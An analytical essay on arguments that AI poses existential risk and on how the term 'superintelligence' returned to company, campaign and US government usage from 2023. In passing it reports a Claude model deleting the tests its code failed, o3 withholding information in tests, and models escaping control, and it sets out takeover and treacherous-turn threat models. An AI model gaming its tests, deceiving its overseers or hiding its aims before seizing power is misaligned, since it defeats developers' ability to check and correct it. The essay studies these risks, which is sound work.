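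Häggström applies the same reasoning to changing goals. If an AI whose goal is to produce paperclips considers switching to protecting ecosystems, it will choose whichever goal leads to more paperclips, which will nearly always be its present one. He allows for odd exceptions. The AI would switch if a more powerful AI promised to maintain a mountain of paperclips in return and threatened to destroy paperclips otherwise.

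Häggström admits that his reply is a little circular, because it assumes that an AI can have a stable final goal. The reply would fail if there were objective moral truths, any sufficiently intelligent agent could learn them, and knowing them compelled the agent to act on them. He doubts that all three conditions hold, but thinks the possibility that they do lowers the risk without removing it. Even if they do hold, people might not be safe, because the true morality might favour replacing them with something happier.

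The philosopher Leonard Dung, in *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*, separates moral understanding from moral motivation. A superintelligence might write excellent ethics papers without caring about their conclusions. Some philosophers hold that anyone who sincerely judges an act to be right must be motivated to do it. Dung answers that this view is about what counts as a sincere moral judgement. If an AI said that killing is wrong and then killed everyone, these philosophers would say it had never sincerely judged killing to be wrong, but that would not make the AI any less dangerous.

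In the LessWrong discussion *Is the argument that AI is an xrisk valid?*, one of the paper's authors asked for comments on it. A commenter pointed out that most people who worry about AI think only that it *could* escape control, whereas the reconstructed premise is that it *would*. The author agreed that certainty might not be necessary. Another commenter noted that people have general intelligence and can reflect on their goals, yet Hitler, a Buddhist seeking nirvana and a mathematician trying to prove Fermat's last theorem pursued very different ones.

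The replies are stronger than the objection. An AI that can revise its goals need not revise them in ways people would like. But Müller and Cannon are right to question whether a powerful AI would have one fixed goal. Amodei's account of models that pick up many humanlike motivations is a reason to doubt that it would. Researchers can test whether such motivations stay stable.

Their method also works on the short argument that AI will transform the economy and people will therefore lose control for good. "Transform" has only one meaning there, but the argument lacks a premise linking the transformation to the loss of control. The philosopher John Hawthorne and his co-authors avoid that gap in an argument about extremely powerful AI. Their two premises are that AI systems will become extremely powerful and that, if they do, they will destroy humanity. Critics can then dispute whichever premise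 they find weaker.

### Four texts

A reader can test the charge on a particular text by checking what the author defends, what the author concludes, and whether the author states a premise connecting the two.

| Text | Claim defended | Conclusion | Bridging premise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Karnofsky, 2016 | At least a 10% chance of transformative AI within 20 years | Risks from AI deserve a very high priority | Left for a later post |
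| Karnofsky, 2022 | Human-level AIs could defeat humanity if they all tried | People should already be worried | Supposed here and defended in other posts |
| Aschenbrenner, 2024 | AI could do practically any remote job by 2027 | An intelligence explosion may follow | Stated: AI will automate AI research |
| Amodei, 2026 | A "country of geniuses" may exist by about 2027 | It could probably take over if it chose to, and might choose to | Stated: developers have poor control over how AI behaves |

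Karnofsky's 2016 post is a documented case of someone using a date for transformative AI to help rank a risk. He wrote that risks from AI would probably have been a focus area even without his 10% estimate, but that the estimate was important for giving them such a high priority. This is legitimate as far as it goes. If takeover requires transformative AI, then by any given date

P(takeover) = P(transformative AI) × P(takeover, given transformative AI)

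A funder needs both the probability that transformative AI arrives and the probability of takeover if it does. In the post, Karnofsky openly gives only the first. A reader who took his 10% as the chance of takeover would be assuming that takeover is certain once transformative AI arrives.

Open Philanthropy's 2024 guide describes transformative AI more narrowly than the 2016 post did, which gives the motte-and-bailey charge a little more support. The change looks like ordinary drift in usage. But someone who took the probability from the broad definition and the danger from the narrow one would overstate the risk, and the mistake is easy to miss because both definitions have the same name.

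Karnofsky comes closest to a motte-and-bailey in his 2022 post, when he tells readers to worry before he explains why AIs would cooperate against people. He infers danger from a claim about ability, but he does so openly and argues about motives elsewhere.

Aschenbrenner's argument from chatbots to superintelligence could fail at many points, but he does not equivocate. He states each step and treats controlling superintelligent systems as a further problem that researchers have yet to solve. A reader can accept his prediction of drop-in remote workers and reject his prediction of an intelligence explosion without misunderstanding him.

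Of the three writers, Amodei is the most open to the motte-and-bailey charge. The geniuses in his scenario for a national security adviser have no rivals and are more capable than his definition of powerful AI requires. A defender could use the scenario to argue that AI could take over, then retreat to the definition when someone called the scenario far-fetched. Amodei doesn't seem to do this himself, since he presents the scenario as a hypothetical and discusses rival AIs separately.

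None of these texts shows the systematic vacillation that Shackel described. The charge is more plausible against people who repeat a forecast or scenario without its author's premises. Even then it may be hard to prove. Shackel wrote in a later post on the Oxford blog Practical Ethics that it is difficult to convict people of intellectual wrongs.

### Several arguments from one premise

A weak premise can support several arguments without trickery. Someone who expects AI to transform the world might fear an AI takeover, a dictator with an automated army, or people slowly losing economic leverage, and each fear depends on different further premises. *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk* presents its arguments separately, with counterarguments, so readers who reject one can see which step they reject.

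Several arguments for the same conclusion add less support if they share a premise. Suppose three arguments each give a 10% chance of catastrophe. If they are independent, the chance that at least one is right is about 27%. But if all three require that developers fail to control AI systems' goals, and the chance of that is 15%, the total can't be more than 15%. A writer who moves from one argument to another under criticism should check whether the same objection applies to both.

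Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, complain that there is "no standard argument to respond to" and no single text that unifies the AI safety community. Their complaint is reasonable, because a critic who spends months refuting one argument may hear that nobody important relied on it. Still, people oppose nuclear weapons for many reasons without a single agreed text, and a supporter of the weapons has to answer each one. Writers on AI risk could make the critic's task easier by saying which argument they rely on most and what would change their minds.

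Changing an argument in response to criticism can also improve it. Garfinkel's worry about justification drift applies mainly to writers who stayed just as confident while their arguments changed. It also matters whether the conclusion changed. Many of the people in Adamczewski's 2019 survey of arguments no longer assumed a sudden jump in AI capabilities and were warning of a different kind of harm. People who were only protecting an old conclusion would have had no reason to do that.

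### When critics make the mirror-image mistake

Critics can make the opposite mistake by refuting the arguments that rely on superintelligence and concluding that every argument about AI risk has failed. Some of these arguments require only transformative AI, which need not be superintelligent.

Müller and Cannon come close to this in one place. They head their conclusion "There is, as yet, no sound argument to existential risk from AI", although the paper examines only one argument, about superintelligence. They are more careful in the text below the heading, where they allow that they may have overlooked another argument and that a highly capable AI with only instrumental intelligence might still cause a catastrophe.

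Dung notes that an AI might plausibly overpower humanity without being a superintelligence, by being better than people in a few strategically important areas. Grace also sets a lower standard than Bostrom's when she outlines the basic case for existential risk. She uses "superhuman" AI to mean systems somewhat more capable than the most capable human. Both claims could be true even if no machine will ever be a thousand times cleverer than Einstein.

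The computer scientist Cal Newport avoids the crudest form of this mistake in *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*. He was responding to Anthropic employees who had said publicly that the kind of AI they were building could kill billions of people within a few years. Newport claims that Anthropic and OpenAI can't create superintelligent AI, but he doesn't infer that their work is harmless.

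Someone persuaded by Newport should lose more of their worry about some dangers than about others. They could almost dismiss the fear that a single AI will outwit the whole world. They should also worry less about automated AI research, at least where the danger comes from the superintelligence it would lead to. But they would have hardly any new reason to feel safe from a president with an automated army, because such an army wouldn't need superintelligence.

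## Why did superintelligence return to the debate after 2023?

Newport had to argue against superintelligence because people had started talking about it again. After 2016, many writers on AI risk had tried to make their case without it. From 2023, AI companies used the word for what they hoped to build, and campaigners used it for what they wanted to stop. By late 2026 the US government was using it for AI of any kind. Some used it in Bostrom's sense, an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all domains, but others meant much less.

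### The companies

OpenAI published "Governance of superintelligence" in May 2023, two months after it released GPT-4. In it, Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever described superintelligence as future AI "dramatically more capable than even AGI", and suggested that the largest projects might need an international inspectorate like the one for nuclear energy. Their forecast was more modest than that definition, saying that within ten years AI could conceivably exceed expert skill in most domains and do as much productive work as one of the largest corporations. AI that was only slightly better than each expert could fulfil that forecast without being a superintelligence in Bostrom's sense.

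In July 2023, OpenAI set up a "Superalignment" team under Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, and promised it a fifth of the computing power the company had secured so far. The team planned to build an automated alignment researcher of roughly human level, then use many copies of it to work out how to control something much stronger. In a footnote, OpenAI said it wrote about superintelligence instead of AGI to stress a much higher level of capability. It didn't know how fast AI would develop, so it chose the harder target. OpenAI disbanded the team in May 2024, after both leaders had left, but continued to use the term. In January 2025, Sam Altman wrote that the company was confident it knew how to build AGI "as we have traditionally understood it" and was beginning to aim beyond that, at superintelligence.

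Sutskever co-founded a company called Safe Superintelligence in June 2024. He and his co-founders announced that its one goal and one product would be a safe superintelligence, which they said was "within reach" but did not define.

Mark Zuckerberg reorganised Meta's AI work into Meta Superintelligence Labs in mid-2025. He told investors that Meta defined superintelligence as AI that surpasses human intelligence in every way. This definition is stricter than Bostrom's in that it covers every domain, but it doesn't specify how large the lead must be. In a public letter, Zuckerberg also promised everyone "personal superintelligence", perhaps delivered through glasses, that would help them reach their goals and be better friends. Here the term is mainly a product name, since a good assistant could do most of this without surpassing human intelligence.

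### The risk writers

*AI 2027*, published by Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors in April 2025, is a month-by-month story about an intelligence explosion, with several milestones defined by capability. AI first becomes better than the best human programmers, then better than the best AI researchers, and finally much better than the best human at every cognitive task, which *AI 2027* defines as superintelligence. In one ending AI kills nearly everyone, and in the other people slow AI development in time. *AI 2027* also predicts that superhuman AI will have a larger impact than the Industrial Revolution. It therefore uses a comparison much like Karnofsky's to explain why AI matters, but Bostrom's concept to explain how people might lose to AI.

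The AI Futures Project, which published *AI 2027*, agreed with Narayanan and Kapoor that AI would take over AI research gradually. Its model has very fast growth, but not the sudden jump of earlier arguments about superintelligence. The group compares this growth to the face of Mount Everest, which is continuous but still dangerous to ski.

Yudkowsky's Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) had never dropped superintelligence from its arguments, but its audience changed. In 2024 MIRI said that its public communication aimed to persuade governments to halt the development of the most advanced AI. Its August 2025 essay "The Problem" concerns AI that substantially surpasses people in all capacities. MIRI argues that nobody should build such AI, at least until scientists agree that it can be done without destroying humanity.

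A month later Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They define a superintelligence as a mind much more capable than any human at almost every problem of prediction and steering (choosing actions that bring about a particular outcome). They exclude problems that leave little room to improve on human performance, such as noughts and crosses, at which no mind can be much better than a careful adult.

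In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published its Statement on Superintelligence. The organisers describe superintelligence as AI that could significantly outperform all humans at essentially all cognitive tasks, which is close to Bostrom's definition. The signatories call for a prohibition on developing it until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely.

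### The governments

A March draft bill from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders (2026) cited the Statement's call for a prohibition as one reason for a moratorium on new AI data centres. In September, Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed to ban superintelligence itself. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary of their bill, counts an AI as superintelligent if it can "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of domains or tasks, if people could easily modify it to do so, or if it can plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity.

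The first test sets a far lower standard than Bostrom's. An AI could pass it by only matching people, and on a "broad range" of tasks rather than virtually all of them. Human-level AI would therefore count as superintelligence and be illegal, and a prosecutor might argue that some current models already pass the test. The second test could cover Karnofsky's 300 million AIs, even though none of them is smarter than a person.

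The bill's sponsors have also described its target in other ways. In a transcript excerpt, Grabien's *Dem Rep. Casar*, Casar describes superintelligence as AI so powerful that people can't control it or turn it off. But a system's intelligence doesn't determine how hard it is to stop. A computer worm, for example, could be stupid and still very hard to stop. According to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026), the bill would also ban systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", including the capacity to deceive humans. OpenAI's o3 withheld relevant information in some of Schoen and colleagues' tests, so that clause, read strictly, could cover models much weaker than any superintelligence.

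President Trump adopted "superintelligence" as a new name for AI in general. He said in September that he would use it because "artificial" makes the technology "sound fake", according to Roll Call. According to *एआई की जगह ‘सुपर इंटेलिजेंस’* in the Indian newspaper Amar Ujala, he chose the name after a social media poll that also offered "Extreme Intelligence" and "Supreme Intelligence".

On 29 September Trump signed *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (White House, 2026), the order behind the Census Bureau's change of wording. The law firm Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026) explains that the order tells federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", but for now gives the new term the same meaning as AI in existing law. That definition covers machine-based systems that make predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives set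 by people, so it includes film recommenders. The order also gave Trump's science adviser 60 days to propose a new legal definition. Only Congress could adopt it, and the order doesn't require anyone to publish the proposal.

The same day, Trump and leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* describes a voluntary, one-page document with four layers of controls and audits: monitoring of models, an internal team to check the monitoring, an external auditor, and a board committee. These commitments apply to companies that train and deploy "frontier models", and removing "Super Intelligence" from the title would not change their meaning.

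The United States and China agreed to talks on AI but used different names for them. After Trump met Xi Jinping in Washington that September, the American side announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). The Chinese statement called it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", according to The Express Tribune's *China, US agree on trade, AI cooperation* (2026).

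| Who used the word | What it covers | Closest meaning |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2023 | AI dramatically more capable than AGI | Bostrom's concept, though the forecast is about AI better than experts |
| Safe Superintelligence, 2024 | No definition | A company and its future product |
| Meta, 2025 | AI that surpasses human intelligence in every way | Bostrom's concept without a required lead, and a product |
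| *AI 2027* | AI much better than the best human at every cognitive task | Bostrom's concept |
| MIRI, "The Problem" | AI that substantially surpasses people in all capacities | Bostrom's concept |
| Yudkowsky and Soares | A mind much better than any human at almost all prediction and steering, where there is room to improve | Bostrom's concept, with an exception for tasks near their limit |
| Statement on Superintelligence | AI that significantly outperforms all humans at essentially all cognitive tasks | Bostrom's concept |
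| Sanders and Casar | AI that matches people across a broad range of tasks, or could disempower them | Human-level AI and anything above it |
| Executive order, 2026 | Whatever the law already calls AI | A new name for AI |
| White House Accord | Commitments for companies with "frontier models" | The title of a policy |
| US-China talks | AI, under a different name in each country | The American title of a dialogue |

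These differences can make people seem to disagree more than they do. In November Trump said he was "100 percent in favor of Super Intelligence" (RadarOnline, *Donald Trump Declares He's '100 Percent in Favor of Super Intelligence'*, 2026). Someone who signed the Statement on Superintelligence could support much of the technology he had in mind. They would still disagree with him about a ban, but we can't infer that disagreement from his slogan.

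### Why Yudkowsky and Soares expect everyone to die

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* is the fullest recent argument that starts from superintelligence. It runs roughly as follows:

1. Machines can become far better than people at prediction and steering. Brains are limited by the size of the skull and the speed of neurons, and computers aren't.
2. Nobody writes a modern AI's goals into it. Engineers write a program that adjusts billions of numbers until the AI performs well, without knowing what most of the numbers do.
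3. Training an AI to succeed at hard tasks makes it act as though it wants things, because a system that keeps finding ways around obstacles succeeds more often.
4. What it ends up wanting has only a loose connection to what its developers rewarded. Evolution favoured ancestors who ate energy-rich food. It gave their descendants a taste for sweetness, and the descendants invented sucralose, which is sweet and has almost no calories.
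5. Hardly any of the strange goals that could result are best served by a world full of free and healthy people.
6. A superintelligence with such goals would be able to defeat humanity, and would have reason to hide its intentions until then.
7. People therefore have to succeed on the first attempt, using methods they have tested only on weaker systems.

Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that if anyone builds a superintelligence with anything like present methods, everyone will die. They want an international ban, with governments using force against illegal data centres if necessary.

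Yudkowsky and Soares depart most from Bostrom on where bad goals come from. Bostrom blamed hurried developers who would choose simple goals. They think nobody can choose an AI's goals, so even a patient developer with a perfect description of human flourishing would fail. Their argument therefore depends on a claim about training, which researchers can study in existing models.

Instrumental convergence and the treacherous turn appear almost unchanged in the fifth and sixth steps. The most important claim in the book is now that there is no second attempt. Discontinuity matters less, because the argument requires AI to become strong enough to win before people understand its goals, and this could happen at the end of a gradual process. The argument doesn't require a single winner either. In *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky had argued that several superintelligences could reach agreements that left people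 out.

### Criticisms of the book

The philosopher Will MacAskill objects to the comparison with evolution. Nobody directed evolution or inspected its results, whereas developers can watch how a model behaves in many situations and retrain it. They are more like dog breeders, who do get fairly tame dogs. Yudkowsky replies that today's methods are already failing. He points to a Claude model that deleted the tests its code had failed instead of fixing the code. This is a fair example of developers not getting what they wanted, but they could see what had happened and try to correct it, as nobody could with evolution. The comparison is most useful as a warning about systems that people can no longer check.

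Clara Collier, reviewing the book in the magazine *Asterisk*, thought its argument relied on a rapid takeoff that the authors hardly defended. Without one, people could learn from weaker systems first, as Garfinkel had expected. Scott Alexander, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, was more sympathetic but also noticed that the book's fictional catastrophe begins with a sudden technical advance.

Yudkowsky denies that slow progress solves the problem. He imagines a city raising a dragon that will one day be able to burn it down. He argues that it makes no difference whether the dragon takes a day or a decade to grow, because at some point the city has to rely on lessons it learned when the dragon was too small to do any harm. He also argues that having a hundred dragons with a hundred owners wouldn't help.

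Critics accept that the situation changes once an AI is strong enough to win, but they ask which of the differences matter. They point out that a machine that works in America usually works in Australia, even though the two places differ. Yudkowsky answers with an example in which two dozen things change once the AI is that strong. Twelve had appeared earlier in a milder form, and clever researchers had anticipated another six, which leaves six that nobody foresaw.

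The size of the risk depends on how likely each surprise is to be fatal. If each of the six independently has a 1% chance of ruining the developers' methods, the chance that at least one does is about 6%. At 10% each, it is 47%, and at 50% it is 98%. The dragon example shows that some risk remains however slowly AI improves, but it gives no reason to choose 98% over 6%. A book that predicts everyone's death needs a figure close to 98%.

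MacAskill also objected that imperfect goals needn't lead to an attempted takeover, much as Grace had argued in 2022. MIRI answers that small differences in goals grow when a very powerful mind pursues its goals to the limit. This holds only if the AI is that relentless, which is one of the things Grace doubted.

Barnett and colleagues treat the book as the closest thing to the standard text they had been looking for, and complain that its theory is unfalsifiable. The complaint is justified for behavioural evidence because, as with Bostrom's treacherous turn, good behaviour by a model doesn't count against the theory. But the second, third and fourth steps are about how training shapes a model's goals. The argument would fail if researchers learned to read those goals reliably and found that they matched what the developers intended.

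### Is superintelligence a useful concept?

Narayanan and Kapoor reject the concept that Yudkowsky and Soares start from. Their essay, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, is subtitled "An alternative to the vision of AI as a potential superintelligence". They argue that intelligence isn't well defined, especially across species, and can't be measured on a single scale. More importantly, they think the focus should be on power, which they define as the ability to modify one's environment, rather than on intelligence. They add that technology has always increased human power.

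The AI Futures Project answers the point about measurement with *On the Impossibility of Super-Sized Machines*, a partly joking 2017 paper by Garfinkel and others that uses the same reasoning to argue that no machine can be larger than a human. Size has no single scale either, since a very long, thin snake is bigger than a person in one way and smaller in another. But a jumbo jet is larger than a person by any sensible measure. Similarly, Mozart was certainly cleverer than a tree shrew, even if it may be pointless to ask whether he was cleverer than Einstein.

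This is a good answer to the claim that the concept is meaningless, but a weaker one to the point about power. People may still be able to control a system that is clearly more intelligent than they are. Whether they can also depends on the system's access and goals, and on the tools people have. Still, intelligence is an important source of power, and the auditing and monitoring that Narayanan and Kapoor recommend would be much less reliable if a system could outwit the auditors.

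Narayanan and Kapoor also predict that there are few real-world tasks at which AI can far outperform people, as it does at chess. They think that chance limits everyone's performance at many other tasks, and that skilled people are already close to the limit. For example, they expect that AI won't meaningfully outperform trained people, particularly teams using simple software, at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections or at persuading people to act against their own interests.

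The AI Futures Project accepts that such limits exist but sees no reason why they should lie exactly at the human level. The best performer in a village of 100 people will usually lose to the best in a city of a million. In 1980, someone looking for the limit of human forecasting might have picked the pundits, but individual "superforecasters" have since done better, and teams and better ways of combining their estimates have improved forecasts further.

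That history shows that people often place the limit too low, but not that there is a great deal of room above the best teams, and the group concedes that there may not be much in forecasting. If an election depends mostly on chance, no mind can predict it much better than a good forecaster. Yudkowsky and Soares's exception for tasks with little room to improve is useful because it means an AI doesn't have to excel at predicting elections to count as superintelligent. An AI could be mediocre at that and still be vastly better than people at hacking or designing weapons.

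Someone can reject the concept of superintelligence and still expect AI to become very capable. A forum post, *Is AI as Normal Technology a misnomer*, notes that Narayanan has described a future in which chief executives could leave most of their big decisions to AI, and reasonably asks how normal that would be. If the executives could no longer tell when the AI's advice was bad, they might lose control of their companies to a system that Narayanan would still not call superintelligent.

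### Explanations for the return

The simplest explanation is that AI improved quickly, and some of the people involved give this as their reason. Zuckerberg wrote in 2025 that Meta had seen "glimpses" of its AI systems improving themselves. Altman turned to superintelligence as he became confident about AGI, which makes sense because a company that expects to reach one target soon will want a name for the next. But OpenAI started using the word in 2023 more because of the progress it expected than the progress it had made. Its best model at the time was GPT-4, which could barely use a computer.

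Incidents seem to have influenced Sanders and Casar more than AI progress did. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reports that Sanders referred to the Hugging Face attack when he announced the bill, and Casar has spoken of models that "escaped human control". The models in that attack were not superintelligent by Bostrom's definition, so the two politicians were using the behaviour of existing AI as a reason to ban something stronger. That is a sensible way to use a warning, but the attack is also a reason to regulate the AI that carried it out.

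Company ambition is also documented, in the companies' own announcements. The claim that they chose the word "superintelligence" to attract investors and staff is conjecture. In its favor, Safe Superintelligence raised a billion dollars within three months of its launch, without a product, and Meta offered some researchers enormous pay. But Safe Superintelligence's co-founder Ilya Sutskever was already one of the most famous researchers in the field and could probably have raised the money under a different name. OpenAI's Superalignment announcement also warned that superintelligence could lead to human extinction, which would be an odd way to attract investors and staff.

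The campaigners had a practical reason to prefer the word "superintelligence", because a ban on superintelligence lets them oppose one kind of AI while supporting others. The Future of Life Institute contrasts superintelligence with useful AI tools, and Casar told reporters that his bill would not pause all AI systems and that he was excited about medical breakthroughs. "Transformative AI" would be a poor target for a ban, since the transformation might include those breakthroughs and nobody could confirm it until it was under way. This is an inference, as the campaigners don't discuss Karnofsky's term. The advantage of "superintelligence" shrinks when legislators define it as loosely as Sanders and Casar do, because a ban on any AI that matches people across many tasks would allow much less.

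Trump's reasons have little to do with any of this. He says "artificial" is inaccurate, and the White House says it wants a name that reflects the technology's promise. The Straits Times' *Trump says US regulator plans to mandate use of ‘super intelligence’ term* (2026), a Bloomberg report, describes the change as part of an attempt to improve AI's poor public image. This is the reporters' interpretation, but a plausible one. If it is right, the choice of name is strange, because campaigners were already using the same word for the AI they most wanted to prohibit.

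There is some evidence that people had become dissatisfied with softer terms, but it concerns "AGI" rather than "transformative AI". In a 2023 footnote, OpenAI treated AGI as too low a target, and by August 2025 Altman was calling it "not a super useful term". None of the companies or campaigners gave dissatisfaction with "transformative AI" as a reason. They may have had no use for that term, because both groups wanted a name for a machine, which the companies hoped to build and the campaigners hoped to forbid.
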